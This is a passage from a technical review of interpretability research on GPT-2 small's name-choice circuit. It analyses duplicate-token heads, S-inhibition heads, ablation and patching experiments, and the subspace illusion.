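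Balogh then counted the heads in four models that met the basic criteria (selectivity above 3, misses under 10%, and average attention to the repeat above 0.05). GPT-2 small has 4 of 144, though Balogh's capacity test excludes one of them, head 3.0, leaving 3. GPT-2 medium has 3 of 384, GPT-2 large has 27 of 720, and Pythia-160M, a small model from a different family, has 4 of 144. Nearly all of these heads are in early layers, and none are in late layers.

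Two ways of knocking out the heads gave contradictory results. Balogh measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on sentences with and without a repeat. Setting the outputs of the four heads to zero raised perplexity by 14.3% on sentences with a repeat and lowered it by 0.3% on the others, as one would expect if the heads only handled repetition. Replacing the outputs with their average over 50 other sentences raised perplexity by 9.3% on sentences with a repeat and 13.0% on those without.

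Balogh trusts the mean ablation more, as Wang and colleagues did, and concludes that the heads also contribute to the processing of new tokens. This is plausible because, when there is no earlier copy, heads 0.1 and 0.5 attend almost entirely to the current token and write something about it, so removing them should affect every position. But then the zero ablation should also have done some damage on sentences without a repeat, and it did none. The mean ablation may itself be harmful, because the inserted average adds a signal that fits no particular token. The zero-ablation result is also uncertain, because the effect of removing control heads varied enormously with the choice of heads. Neither experiment establishes how much of these heads' work concerns repetition.

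### Head 3.0: a duplicate-token head or a general one?

Based on the capacity experiment, Balogh reclassified head 3.0 as a "prefix-attention head", which attends to all earlier tokens whether or not they match the current one. Its false positive rate was 100% at every load, even with only 5 distinct tokens, and three control heads had the same rate. Balogh also ranks it 50th of 144 heads by duplicate score, while Wang and colleagues place it in the top three.

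The control heads, 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10, undermine the conclusion. The first two are the sharp induction heads of the Mary-and-John circuit. Induction heads attend very selectively when a token has occurred before, yet both failed the test at every load. A false positive rate of 100% therefore cannot show that a head attends indiscriminately.

The test measures where a head's attention goes when the current token has no earlier copy. Heads 0.1, 0.5 and 1.11 can pass because they mostly attend to the current token, which Balogh does not count. Head 3.0 mostly attends to earlier positions instead. In the random sequences of Yamagiwa and colleagues, its attention to the current token averaged 0.163. Even if all of that fell in the first half of the sequence, where tokens have no earlier copy, the average there would be at most a third. At least two thirds of the attention therefore went to earlier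 positions, far above a threshold of 0.1. A head like this fails the test however accurately it finds a copy when one exists.

When nothing matches, the head's attention most likely goes to the first token of the text. Yamagiwa and colleagues cite several studies that found excessive attention on that token. Balogh defines a false positive by total attention to the prefix and doesn't mention leaving out the first token. If the first token counts, any head that defaults to it will fail at every load, as head 3.0 and the controls did.

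Balogh's other measurements are also evidence against a general prefix head. Head 3.0's attention to a repeated word was 51 times the attention from an unrepeated word to a random earlier position, whereas a head that attended to everything alike would have a ratio near 1. Balogh argues that the high ratio is compatible with broad attention because the repeated tokens are part of the prefix. That would explain the high attention to repeated words, but not why a random earlier position received only 0.005 of the attention, which adds up to less than 0.05 over the nine or so earlier words of such a sentence. In the similarity experiment, too, the share of probes to which head 3.0 responded fell from 59% at a cosine of 0.9 to zero at 0.4. In an analysis of 600 probe tokens that used the same threshold on total attention, about a fifth activated none of the four heads, which would be impossible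 if head 3.0 responded to every probe.

Balogh's explanation for the reclassification also has a gap. In an earlier version of the experiment, text length and the number of distinct tokens rose together, and head 3.0 followed the Bloom filter curve, with fitted values that imply about 2% false positives at 5 tokens and 69% at 50. Balogh attributes that curve to text length. But when Balogh later held the number of distinct tokens at 50 and varied the length from 55 to 200, the false positive rate was 100% at every length. Length alone cannot have produced the original curve, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way. Attention to the first token would explain the 100%, but it would explain the original 2% only if the earlier experiment counted attention differently.

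Balogh's 50th-place ranking of head 3.0 is hard to reconcile with other work. Balogh says only that the ranking follows the identification procedure from the original study. Yamagiwa and colleagues score head 3.0 almost five times as high as head 0.1, which Balogh ranks second. The features in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* also mark head 3.0 as a duplicate-token head, and *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) identifies its main role as writing a "duplicate token" signal. Balogh also notes that knocking out head 3.0 barely changed perplexity, which is consistent with a minor role on ordinary sentences. On the Mary-and-John task, however, the circuit still lost performance without it.

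Head 3.0 is therefore a duplicate-token head by the usual definition, since it attends strongly to an earlier copy when there is one. It is not a membership test in Balogh's sense, because its total attention to earlier tokens is high with or without a repeat. A later head could still distinguish the two cases if the position head 3.0 attends to by default, when there is no repeat, contributes a small or constant value. Rerunning the capacity experiment with attention broken down by position would show whether that default is the first token, the filler or something else.

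## What the head writes once it has found a copy

When a duplicate-token head at S2 attends to S1, it could pass on a flag that the current token has occurred before, the identity of the repeated token, or the position of the earlier copy. Later heads could use each of these differently. A flag alone would let a later head avoid the marked name but would not include the position where that name first appeared. If the head passed on the position, a later head could avoid whatever name is there.

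| Content | At the second "John" in the example | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | the token is a repeat | replace the first "John" with a third name |
| Identity | the repeated token is "John" | replace both Johns with "Paul" |
| Place | the earlier copy is the fourth token | swap "Mary" and "John" in the first clause |

The second and third edits each change one thing, but the first also removes the earlier copy's position, because no earlier copy remains. Path patching with three random names changes all three contents at once. Wang and colleagues hypothesised that the heads write the earlier copy's position, but they did not check this against the heads' OV matrices.

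The token's identity adds the least information. S2 holds the same token as S1, so the residual stream at S2 contains the name before any head looks for a copy.

### First-layer heads write a token vector and an average position

A first-layer head reads only token vectors and position vectors, so its output is easy to write down. Suppose a token $t$ has occurred at positions $i_1, \dots, i_n$, where $i_n$ is the current position, and the head attends only to these positions, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ that sum to one. Each position holds the same token vector $e_t$ plus its own position vector.

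Layer normalisation rescales this sum to a length of $\sqrt{768}$, about 27.7, before the head reads it. In GPT-2 small, token and position vectors are nearly at right angles once one subtracts their averages (their mean cosine similarity is about 0.05), and from about position 100 the position vectors have a length of about 3.35. The scaling factor $c_t$ therefore depends on the token and hardly at all on the position:

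$$c_t \approx \frac{\sqrt{768}}{\sqrt{|e_t|^2 + 3.35^2}}, \qquad h \approx c_t\, W_O W_V \left(e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, p_{i_k}\right)$$

The token part of this output is the same whether the token is new or repeated. For a new token, the head attends only to the current position and passes on $e_t$. For a repeated token, the head splits its attention among several positions, but they all hold $e_t$, so the weighted average is still $e_t$. To this extent, heads 0.1 and 0.5 act as a second token embedding, adding a vector that depends only on the current token.

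Only the position part separates a repeat from a first occurrence. The difference between the two outputs is

$$c_t\, W_O W_V \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \left(p_{i_k} - p_{i_n}\right)$$

A first-layer head that attends only to matching tokens therefore cannot write a flag for repetition that doesn't depend on position. Any later component that needs such a flag has to work it out from the positions.

In the Mary-and-John sentence, a head that splits its attention evenly at S2 passes on half of $p_4$ and half of $p_{10}$. If the first clause has "John and Mary" instead, $p_2$ replaces $p_4$. The output therefore varies with the position of the earlier copy, as Wang and colleagues supposed, although it also includes the current position. The algebra doesn't show how large the difference is after the OV matrix, or whether a later head reads it. The formula is also less accurate for a 14-token sentence,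 because the figure of 3.35 applies only from about position 100. It fits head 0.10 worst, since that head gives only about a quarter of its attention to repeats.

### How neuron 1168 responds to distant repeats

The first components that can use this output are the 3,072 neurons of the first layer's MLP. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and activates when that sum is high enough. The scale of the MLP's layer normalisation stays close to 1.2, so one can treat the contributions of different heads as additive.

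The function $f(j)$ gives the amount that the position vector $p_j$ adds to a neuron's input when head 0.5 passes it on with full attention weight. For the neurons that depend most on this information, $f$ is close to a straight line that crosses zero near position 500. For neuron 1168, the line falls by roughly 0.01 per position.

Suppose a token at position 500 has an earlier copy at position 200, with $f(500) = 0$ and $f(200) = 3$. Head 0.5 splits its attention about equally between the two positions, so it adds about $(f(500) + f(200))/2 = (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5$. For a new token at position 500, it adds $f(500) = 0$. A repeated token therefore gets a higher value than a new token at the same position.

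However, a new token at position 350 also gets 1.5, and one at position 250 gets 2.5. The average position alone therefore cannot identify a repeat, since a high value can come either from an earlier copy or from the token itself being early in the text.

The remaining first-layer heads supply the missing information, which is the current position. Most of them attend only to the last 30 tokens or so, and head 0.3 attends almost entirely to the last few. The position vectors they pass on are therefore close to that of the current token. Head 0.11 is an exception, spreading its attention almost evenly over the whole text. The current position vector also reaches the MLP directly. Together these contributions slope upward and cancel the downward slope of head 0.5. Write $g(i)$ for their sum at position $i$. The total position input to the neuron is then

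$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \left(f(i_k) - f(i_n)\right) + \left[f(i_n) + g(i_n)\right]$$

The term in square brackets is what a new token would get. After about the first 200 tokens, it stays around −0.2 at any position. The first term is zero for a new token. If the weights are equal and $f$ is a straight line, the first term grows in proportion to the average distance back to the token's occurrences, counting the current one as zero.

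| Case | From head 0.5 alone | Total position input |
|---|---|---|
| New token at 500 | 0 | −0.2 |
| New token at 350 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| New token at 250 | 2.5 | −0.2 |
| Token at 500, copy at 200 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

An average distance of 100 tokens raises the input to neuron 1168 by about 1.0, so the neuron tends to become active only after the first hundred tokens of a text, and only for distant repeats. A copy six tokens back, as in the Mary-and-John sentence, would add about 0.03, which is far too little to activate it. The neuron shows that the model can turn a position average into a sign of repetition, but it cannot be part of the circuit for that sentence. Head 0.1, which attends more to nearby copies, is a more likely source of position information there.

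On ordinary text, neuron 1168 responds most strongly to words that return occasionally, such as a key term that appears once a paragraph. Very common words don't activate it, and the formula doesn't support the explanation that their occurrences are too close together. If "the" appeared every ten tokens in a 500-token text, its earlier occurrences would lie about 250 tokens back on average by the end, and attention spread evenly over them would raise the neuron's input by about 2.5. The discrepancy might come from head 0.5's unusual treatment of some very common tokens, or from the contribution of the token vectors, which this calculation leaves out. It is also unknown whether any later component uses the neuron.

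The neuron also shows what mean ablation can miss. The other heads' contributions depend almost entirely on position. If the reference prompts keep every token's position fixed, replacing those heads' outputs with their averages changes almost nothing, and a circuit analysis would attribute the neuron's behavior to head 0.5, and perhaps 0.1, alone. Yet without the other heads, the neuron's activation could not distinguish a repeated token from an early one. Wang and colleagues built their reference prompts from the same templates as their test prompts, so their knockouts would also miss such contributions.

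### Two directions in the output of head 3.0

The argument about first-layer heads does not apply to head 3.0. Its input has passed through three layers, so the vectors at S1 and S2 can differ in more than their position. When there is no earlier copy, the head attends mostly to other tokens instead of the current one. Its output can therefore differ between new and repeated tokens even if that output carries no information about position.

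*Talking Heads* looked for such a signal in the head's weights. The method, singular value decomposition, rewrites the head's OV matrix as a sum of 64 simple parts:

$$W_O W_V = \sum_{m=0}^{63} s_m\, u_m v_m^\top$$

Component $m$ measures how far the input points along a direction $v_m$, multiplies the result by $s_m$, and writes it along a direction $u_m$. The components are numbered from zero, largest first, so 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 are the second and third largest of head 3.0.

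To find out which components feed a later head, the study uses the composition score of Elhage and colleagues. For an earlier matrix $A$ and a later matrix $B$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CS}(A, B) = \frac{\lVert BA \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert\, \lVert B \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Applied to whole heads, the score is too noisy to be useful. Pairs of heads that are known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

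Between two single components, the score is the absolute cosine between the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. The score for a whole head combines 64 such cosines, which can hide a strong match. In an invented example with 64 equally large components, suppose two have a cosine of 0.25 with the reader's direction and the other 62 have 0.036, a typical value for random directions in 768 dimensions. The two matching components score seven times as high as the rest, but the whole head scores only 0.057, compared with 0.036 for a head with no match.

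*Talking Heads* split head 3.0 in this way and found that components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 match the values of the S-inhibition heads far better than the other 62 do. The study then ran the model on long sequences of random tokens with duplicates inserted, and the same two directions separated duplicates from other tokens quite well. The signal therefore does not depend on names or on the structure of the Mary-and-John sentence.

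To test whether the signal affects the choice of name, the researchers used 200 Mary-and-John sentences, half with the recipient's name (IO) first and half with the subject's (S1) first. They added a multiple of the two directions to the residual stream at IO or S1, just before the S-inhibition heads, and measured how much more attention name mover 9.9 gave to IO than to S1. Adding or subtracting the signal changed which name the head avoided. The control components, 3.0.0 and 3.0.3, had no such effect.

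The added vector comes from the weights and is the same for every sentence, so it contains neither a name nor the position of an earlier copy. Adding it nevertheless changes the outcome, which is evidence that the head writes a flag marking whichever position holds it, rather than a message identifying the token. The amount that head 3.0 normally writes along these two directions could still vary with the position of the earlier copy. The random-token test would not reveal this, because it only sorted tokens into duplicates and others.

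The size of the intervention is another reason for caution. The multiples ranged from −200 to 200, while the random tokens had values between about −6 and 4 along the two directions. If both scales use the same unit, most of the experiment took place far outside the model's normal range. Interventions on a few chosen directions can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's usual computation. The study includes a numerical check for this problem, but only for the components of the S-inhibition heads. Its experiment with removing single components from the weights is also limited to those heads. For head 3.0, the causal evidence comes from adding the signal, which doesn't show how much the model relies on it.

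### Why a comparison of whole heads shows no link

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the overlap between heads in a different way, and their strongest links through values include none from a duplicate-token head to an S-inhibition head. A head in GPT-2 small can write only to a 64-dimensional part of the 768-dimensional stream, and its value matrix can read only from another 64-dimensional part. The projection kernel measures how much two such subspaces overlap. Write $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_{64}$ for the principal angles between them, which one finds by matching the closest pair of directions first, then the next closest at right angles to these, and so on. The score is

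$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{m=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_m$$

It is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. Two random subspaces of this size score about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$.

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. Yamagiwa and colleagues diagrammed the 20 highest-scoring pairs each for queries, keys and values. Only one of the 20 value pairs, from 10.0 to 11.3, joins two heads to which they assign a role in the Mary-and-John task. Many of the others lead into 11.3 or into 4.7, an identity head.

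This is weak evidence against the channel in head 3.0. The projection kernel counts all 64 directions equally, however strongly the head uses them, so a channel of two directions can add at most about 2 points to a score whose maximum is 64. If the output of head 3.0 and the values of an S-inhibition head shared two directions exactly and were otherwise random, the expected score would rise only from 5.3 to about 7.0. The duplicate channel may match less closely than that, and the diagram includes only one pair in 475.

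The kernel also performs poorly on values in general. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether high-scoring pairs pick out the 36 heads that have a role in the task, using a measure of precision and recall on which a random ranking scores about 0.25. The kernel scored 0.446 for links through queries and 0.451 for keys, but only 0.289 for values. Two other measures of weight similarity scored 0.409 and 0.428 on values.

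Their one explicit remark about duplicate-token heads and S-inhibition heads concerns keys, where the overlap is small and no such link appears even among the 30 strongest pairs. But their list of duplicate-token heads has head 0.5 instead of head 0.10, which path patching had connected to the keys.

Both methods miss some links that experiments support. The projection kernel clearly shows the link from previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads, but *Talking Heads* found no component that stood out for that link between heads 4.11 and 5.5. Both methods also leave out the MLPs, whereas path patching lets the MLPs recompute. Head 0.1 could affect the S-inhibition heads through the first MLP, and that effect would not appear in a direct comparison of the heads' weights.

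### An output component that fires on repeated tokens

*Weights Read and Write Features* splits each of GPT-2 small's 72 weight matrices into 6,144 components, many more than a singular value decomposition can produce. Like a singular component, each one reads one direction and writes one direction, but the components need not be at right angles to each other, and each has a gate that switches it on for some tokens and off for others. Training on two billion tokens selects components so that about 32 active ones per token reproduce the matrix's output. The same gates must also work for reconstructing the model's activations, which is meant to keep the components interpretable.

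One component of the fourth layer's output matrix, labelled 224O, behaves as one would expect of a duplicate signal, firing when a name or another token repeats. It belongs mainly to head 3.0. In the Mary-and-John sentence, its second-largest input is a value component that fires mainly on the word "John". (Query and key components with the same number make the head attend from S2 to S1.) An input specific to one name therefore contributes to an output that is not specific to any name. This is the most direct evidence that head 3.0 turns a match between two particular tokens into a general signal that a token has repeated.

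The study checked the component's label with two kinds of artificial prompt. The first contained 60 random tokens followed by the same tokens in shuffled order, and the second contained 12 names followed by 120 more drawn from the same 12. The score was the component's average activity on repeated tokens minus its average on first occurrences. Component 224O ranked first on random tokens and second on names. Shuffling removes the fixed distance between copies, which was a weakness of the doubled sequences used for the duplicate score. It also prevents an induction head from using the order of the first half to predict the second.

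But in both prompts every repeat comes after every first occurrence, so a component that simply became more active later in a text would also score well. A control prompt of 120 different tokens could rule this out. A pure position effect is less likely because the component fires on repeated names and tokens in other text.

A more serious caveat is that the firing pattern of 224O does not by itself show that head 3.0 detects the repeat. The gate for an output matrix reads the residual stream after the attention step, which contains the outputs of all the heads in that layer and everything that earlier layers wrote. Heads 0.1 and 0.5 may already have left signs of repetition there. If so, the gate could switch 224O on at repeated tokens even if head 3.0's own output did not distinguish them.

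Component 224O also accounts for only part of what head 3.0 passes on. At S2, 224O feeds two value components of S-inhibition head 8.6, both of which fire on names and pronouns, and more strongly on later mentions. Among the components of head 3.0, 224O is only the third-largest contributor to one and the fourth-largest to the other. The larger contributors may carry the earlier copy's position, the name, or something else. These rankings come from a single sentence and leave out the layer normalisation between the two heads.

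The study did not examine sentences with three different names, in which head 3.0 has no repeated name to find. Comparing 224O's activity on such sentences with its activity on the original ones would show how much of the signal depends on repetition. Comparing the direction that 224O writes with the directions of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 would also help. If it lies close to the plane they span, the two studies have probably found the same signal by different methods.

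## How the repeat signal reaches the S-inhibition heads

What a duplicate-token head writes at S2 matters to the task only if a later head reads it. Wang and colleagues argue that four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 do so, and that they use the result to steer the name movers away from the subject. The argument has four steps:

1. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend from END to S2, and their output changes the queries of the name movers.
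2. This output contains a token signal (which name the subject is) and a position signal (where its first mention stands). The position signal has the larger effect.
3. The S-inhibition heads depend on duplicate-token and induction heads, mainly through their values at S2.
4. What the duplicate-token and induction heads supply is almost entirely the position signal.

The evidence is stronger for the S-inhibition heads than for the duplicate-token heads.

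### How the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers

A name mover copies whatever name it attends to, so its values do little to select between the names. When Wang and colleagues passed a name's vector through each name mover's OV matrix, that name was among the five highest-scoring outputs in over 95% of cases. The keys at IO and S1 cannot contain information about the repeat, because both positions come before S2. The preference for IO over S1 must therefore come from the query at END.

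Wang and colleagues patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Patching the paths from heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 significantly reduced the logit difference. Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to IO, so Wang and colleagues called the four heads S-inhibition heads. On average, these heads give S2 an attention weight of 0.51. Wang and colleagues say they don't understand why the heads attend to S2.

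No single S-inhibition head accounts for most of the group's effect. Removing all four heads from the isolated circuit lowers its logit difference from about 3.1 to 0.24. Restoring only 8.10 raises it to 1.01, only 7.9 to 0.92, only 8.6 to 0.86 and only 7.3 to 0.43. These separate gains add up to about 2.3, less than the gain of about 2.9 from restoring all four together.

S-inhibition heads are easy to miss with methods that score components one at a time. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) tested edge attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of each connection. With a strict cut-off, it lost some of these heads because their individual scores were low. A hybrid method that first applied a generous cut-off and then pruned the remaining connections kept all four.

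### Separating the name from its position

In an ordinary sentence, the token signal and the position signal exclude the same name. If "John" is the subject and the second name, for example, "avoid John" and "avoid the second name" have the same effect. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' output on the original sentence with their output on a different sentence, then recomputed the rest of the model.

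They made the other sentences with three edits. Replacing both names with random ones keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. Swapping the two names in the first clause keeps the token signal and inverts the position signal. Making the other person the subject inverts both. Combinations of these edits give all six cases. In the table, the original sentence is always "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the logit difference is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John":

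| Sentence that supplies the S-inhibition output | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference | Fit | Measured minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John …, John gave | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 |
| When Anna and Paul …, Paul gave | random | original | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| When John and Mary …, Mary gave | inverted | original | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| When John and Mary …, John gave | original | inverted | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 |
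| When Paul and Anna …, Paul gave | random | inverted | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 |
| When Mary and John …, Mary gave | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 |

The position signal determines which name the model ranks higher, "Mary" with the original signal and "John" with the inverted one, whichever token signal it receives. The token signal changes only the size of the gap between the names. Inverting both signals produces a gap in favor of "John" that is nearly as large as the original gap in favor of "Mary", so these four heads carry most of the information that the model uses to choose between the names.

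The fit in the table comes from a simple formula. Let $S_{pos}$ be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and let $S_{tok}$ be 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. Then

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{pos} + 0.99\, S_{tok}$$

The average error is 0.28, or about 8% of the baseline (Wang and colleagues report 7%). The effects of the two signals are nearly additive. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the token signal is original, by 4.41 when it is random and by 4.93 when it is inverted.

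However, the formula is too low in all six cases, and adding a constant of 0.28 cuts the average error to about 0.10. The constant would represent a small preference for the right name that does not depend on what the S-inhibition heads write, perhaps from other heads that also influence the name movers. This is only a suggestion, since there are six measurements and three adjustable numbers.

All six sentences also repeat a name, so a flag that marks S2 as a repeat, without a name or a position, would be the same in every case, and the experiment could not detect its effect. The results are compatible with the flag-like directions that *Talking Heads* found in head 3.0, but are not evidence for them.

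### What the duplicate-token heads supply

The S-inhibition heads hardly attend to S1, so they must get its position from somewhere else, most likely S2. Wang and colleagues patched the paths from every earlier head at S2 into the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads. Patching the queries had no significant direct effect, patching the keys had some, and patching the values had the most. The logit difference fell significantly when they patched the value paths from four heads: the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 and the sharp induction heads 5.5 and 6.9.

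The attention of all four heads depends on the position of S1, so Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads produce the position signal. They replaced the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from sentences with a different position signal. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they instead used sentences with a different name in the same positions, the fall was less than 8% as large.

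The S-inhibition heads still pass on a token signal, which must come from somewhere else. The source is probably S2 itself, because a head that attends to S2 can copy the subject's name without help from a duplicate-token head. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes the duplicate-token heads as writing both the position and the identity of the repeated name. This may be accurate, since first-layer heads do write a vector that depends on the token, but judging by the 8% figure, the identity part has little effect on the answer.

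The 88% figure doesn't show how much the duplicate-token heads contribute on their own, because Wang and colleagues patched them together with the induction heads. The knockouts inside the isolated circuit come closer to an answer, especially the gain from putting back one head at a time:

| Duplicate-token heads left in the isolated circuit | Logit difference | Gain over none |
|---|---|---|
| all three | about 3.1 | about 2.5 |
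| none | 0.60 | – |
| 0.1 only | 1.90 | 1.30 |
| 0.10 only | 1.66 | 1.06 |
| 3.0 only | 1.05 | 0.45 |

Removing the three duplicate-token heads reduces the circuit's logit difference by about four-fifths, even with the induction heads still in place. Restoring head 0.1 alone recovers about half of the loss, and restoring head 3.0 alone recovers less than a fifth. The gains from restoring each of the three heads separately add up to 2.81, slightly more than the gain from restoring them together, so their contributions overlap a little, whereas those of the S-inhibition heads reinforce each other.

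If other heads can substitute for the three in the full model, GPT-2 small depends on them less than these figures suggest.

### What "position" means

The position signal could encode the absolute position of S1, its distance from S2, or its rank as the first or second name. Wang and colleagues tested absolute position by replacing the S-inhibition heads' output with their output on sentences with a longer prefix, which moves S1 and S2 by the same amount. The logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after it, so the signal does not depend on S1's absolute position.

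Wang and colleagues expected most of the signal to be about the distance between S1 and S2. They had not verified this, and their templates give a reason to doubt that distance alone would be enough. The second "John" comes eight tokens after the first in both "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John" and "When Mary and John got a ball at the school, John", but the subject is the first name in one sentence and the second name in the other. The number eight alone would not identify which name to avoid, so a head would also need information about the rest of the sentence.

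*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* offers a simpler account. The features active at S2 in layers 5 and 6 distinguish whether the repeated name comes before or after the "and" that joins the two names. To test this, the study replaced the attention output of both layers at S2 with output from very different sentences, which used random names but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The patched model kept 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting these outputs to zero. If the features encode whether the repeated name came first or second, that would also explain why the prefix has no effect.

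The result fits the attention pattern of the induction heads in layers 5 and 6, which attend to the token after S1. That token is "and" if the subject is the first name and another word, such as "went", if it is the second. The result does not cover the duplicate-token heads, which attend to S1 itself.

Head 3.0 could in principle obtain the same information. If S1 is the second name, the token before it is "and", and the previous-token head 2.2 can copy this to S1 before layer 3. Head 0.1 cannot obtain it, because it is in the first layer and passes on only a mixture of the position vectors of S1 and S2. A later component would have to compare this mixture with the position of S2 to work out the distance between S1 and S2, much as neuron 1168 does for more distant repeats. How the model turns head 0.1's output into a choice between the first and second name is unknown.

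### Opposite effects through the keys

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also affect the S-inhibition heads' keys at S2. Patching the key path raises the logit difference, whereas patching the value path lowers it, so in the unmodified model these two heads help the task through the values and hurt it through the keys.

The key at S2 determines how much attention the S-inhibition heads give to that position. A plausible explanation is that the output of heads 0.1 and 3.0 makes S2 a slightly worse match for the query at END, so the S-inhibition heads read a useful signal with slightly less weight. But path patching removes information about the repeat and the name together, so either could be responsible for the effect.

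Because of the reversal, knocking out head 0.1 removes both a helpful and a harmful effect, so the fall in logit difference understates what the head contributes through the values.

The three fuzzy heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, instead help the task through the keys. Wang and colleagues suggest that they amplify the position signal, since a better key at S2 would make the S-inhibition heads read more of what the other heads wrote there. This would explain why head 0.10 alone restores so much of the circuit's performance without a large effect on the values. The induction heads would still supply the position signal in the values, and head 0.10 would increase the S-inhibition heads' attention to S2. Nobody has checked whether this attention falls when head 0.10 is missing.

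### The first MLP

The path from head 0.1 to the S-inhibition heads may also run through the first MLP, which directly follows heads 0.1 and 0.10. The model fails the task without this MLP.

The failure has at least two possible causes. The first MLP may process the output of the duplicate-token heads, for instance by turning a mixture of position vectors into a clearer sign of repetition. It may also complete the representation of every token, so removing it would disturb all later heads whether or not a name repeats. Wang and colleagues treated it partly in this second way when they tested the name movers' copying, because they took each name's vector from the residual stream after the first MLP instead of from the embedding table.

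"Interpretability in the Wild" leaves a closer study of the MLPs to future work. Repeating the path patching from head 0.1 to the S-inhibition heads' values, with the first MLP frozen at its original output, would show how much of the effect depends on that MLP. Head 3.0 doesn't need this test because it comes after the first MLP, so its output can't pass through it.

### A signal with one dimension

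The subject in these sentences is either the first or the second name, so the position signal has only two values, and one direction in the residual stream would be enough to carry it. *Talking Heads* looked for such directions in the weights, using the method that isolated two components of head 3.0. It compared the direction written by each component of the S-inhibition heads with what the queries of name mover 9.9 read.

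One component stood out in each of the four heads: 7.3.1, 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1. The match for 8.6.2, for instance, was five standard deviations above the average for its head. When the study set these components to zero one at a time, the inhibition score, which is head 9.9's attention to IO minus its attention to S1, usually fell by 7% to 14%. But the edit had little effect in head 7.3, which also restores the least of the four in the knockouts of Wang and colleagues.

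In a second experiment, the study replaced a head's output with a multiple of its component's direction. This bypasses the head's attention, so no information from S2 can reach the output. For component 8.10.1, a multiple of one sign made head 9.9 avoid the first name and a multiple of the opposite sign made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was the subject. Control components did not have this effect. The direction therefore indicates whether to avoid the first or second name, but does not identify the names themselves.

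The selected single directions preserve less than half of the effect. When the study kept only the best-matching component in each of the four heads and removed the other 63, the inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only each head's largest component, which need not match what the name movers read, left a score of 0.04. The replacement experiment used multiples of up to 200, so the caution about the size of the intervention on head 3.0 applies here too.

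### The subspace illusion

Interventions on a direction can succeed even if the model never uses that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this the subspace illusion and explains it with a network that has one input $x$ and three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it always equals $x$, which reaches it through the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but is always zero.

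An input of 1 gives the hidden values $(1, 0, 1)$, and an input of 5 gives $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching from the second run into the first along the direction $(1, 1, 0)$, which doesn't involve the third unit, gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, just as if the direction stored the input. The patch moved the variation from the disconnected first unit into the second unit, which the network normally doesn't use.

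The same thing happens in GPT-2 small. The study trained directions that would make the model behave as if the two names had changed places, and tested them at END in layer 8, after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers. One direction was in the MLP and the other in the residual stream. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed, where more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. It also gives the share of sentences in which the model's answer changed to the wrong name:

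| What the patch replaces at END, layer 8 | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
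| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

By this test, the direction in the MLP only appears to carry name position. Most of its effect disappears when the part with no connection to the output is removed, and replacing all of the MLP's activations does nothing useful. The direction in the residual stream passes the same test. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names.

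The last row also agrees with the 2022 experiments. The patched sentences keep the same subject and swap the names in the first clause, which inverts only the position signal. When Wang and colleagues made this change in the output of the four S-inhibition heads alone, the logit difference fell 128%, from 3.55 to −0.99. Replacing the whole residual stream at END reduced it by 123.6%. Although the two experiments used different samples of sentences, the similar results suggest that the S-inhibition heads supply nearly all the information about name position available at END after layer 8.

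*Talking Heads* responds to the objection by patching its inhibition directions between pairs of minimally different sentences. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference and changed 35% of the answers. The baseline, patching all the MLP's activations, gave −8% and 0%, but beating it proves little because no one expected to find the signal there. A more informative comparison is with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention, which gave 111.5% and 45.1%.

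The strongest defence against the illusion is how the study found its directions. It is a particular risk when researchers train a direction to change the output, because training will combine an unused path with a disconnected one if that produces the change. *Talking Heads* took its directions from the weights of heads that earlier experiments had linked to the task, and chose them by how well they match what a name mover reads. This makes an accidental match with an unused path much less likely.

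### One direction, several heads

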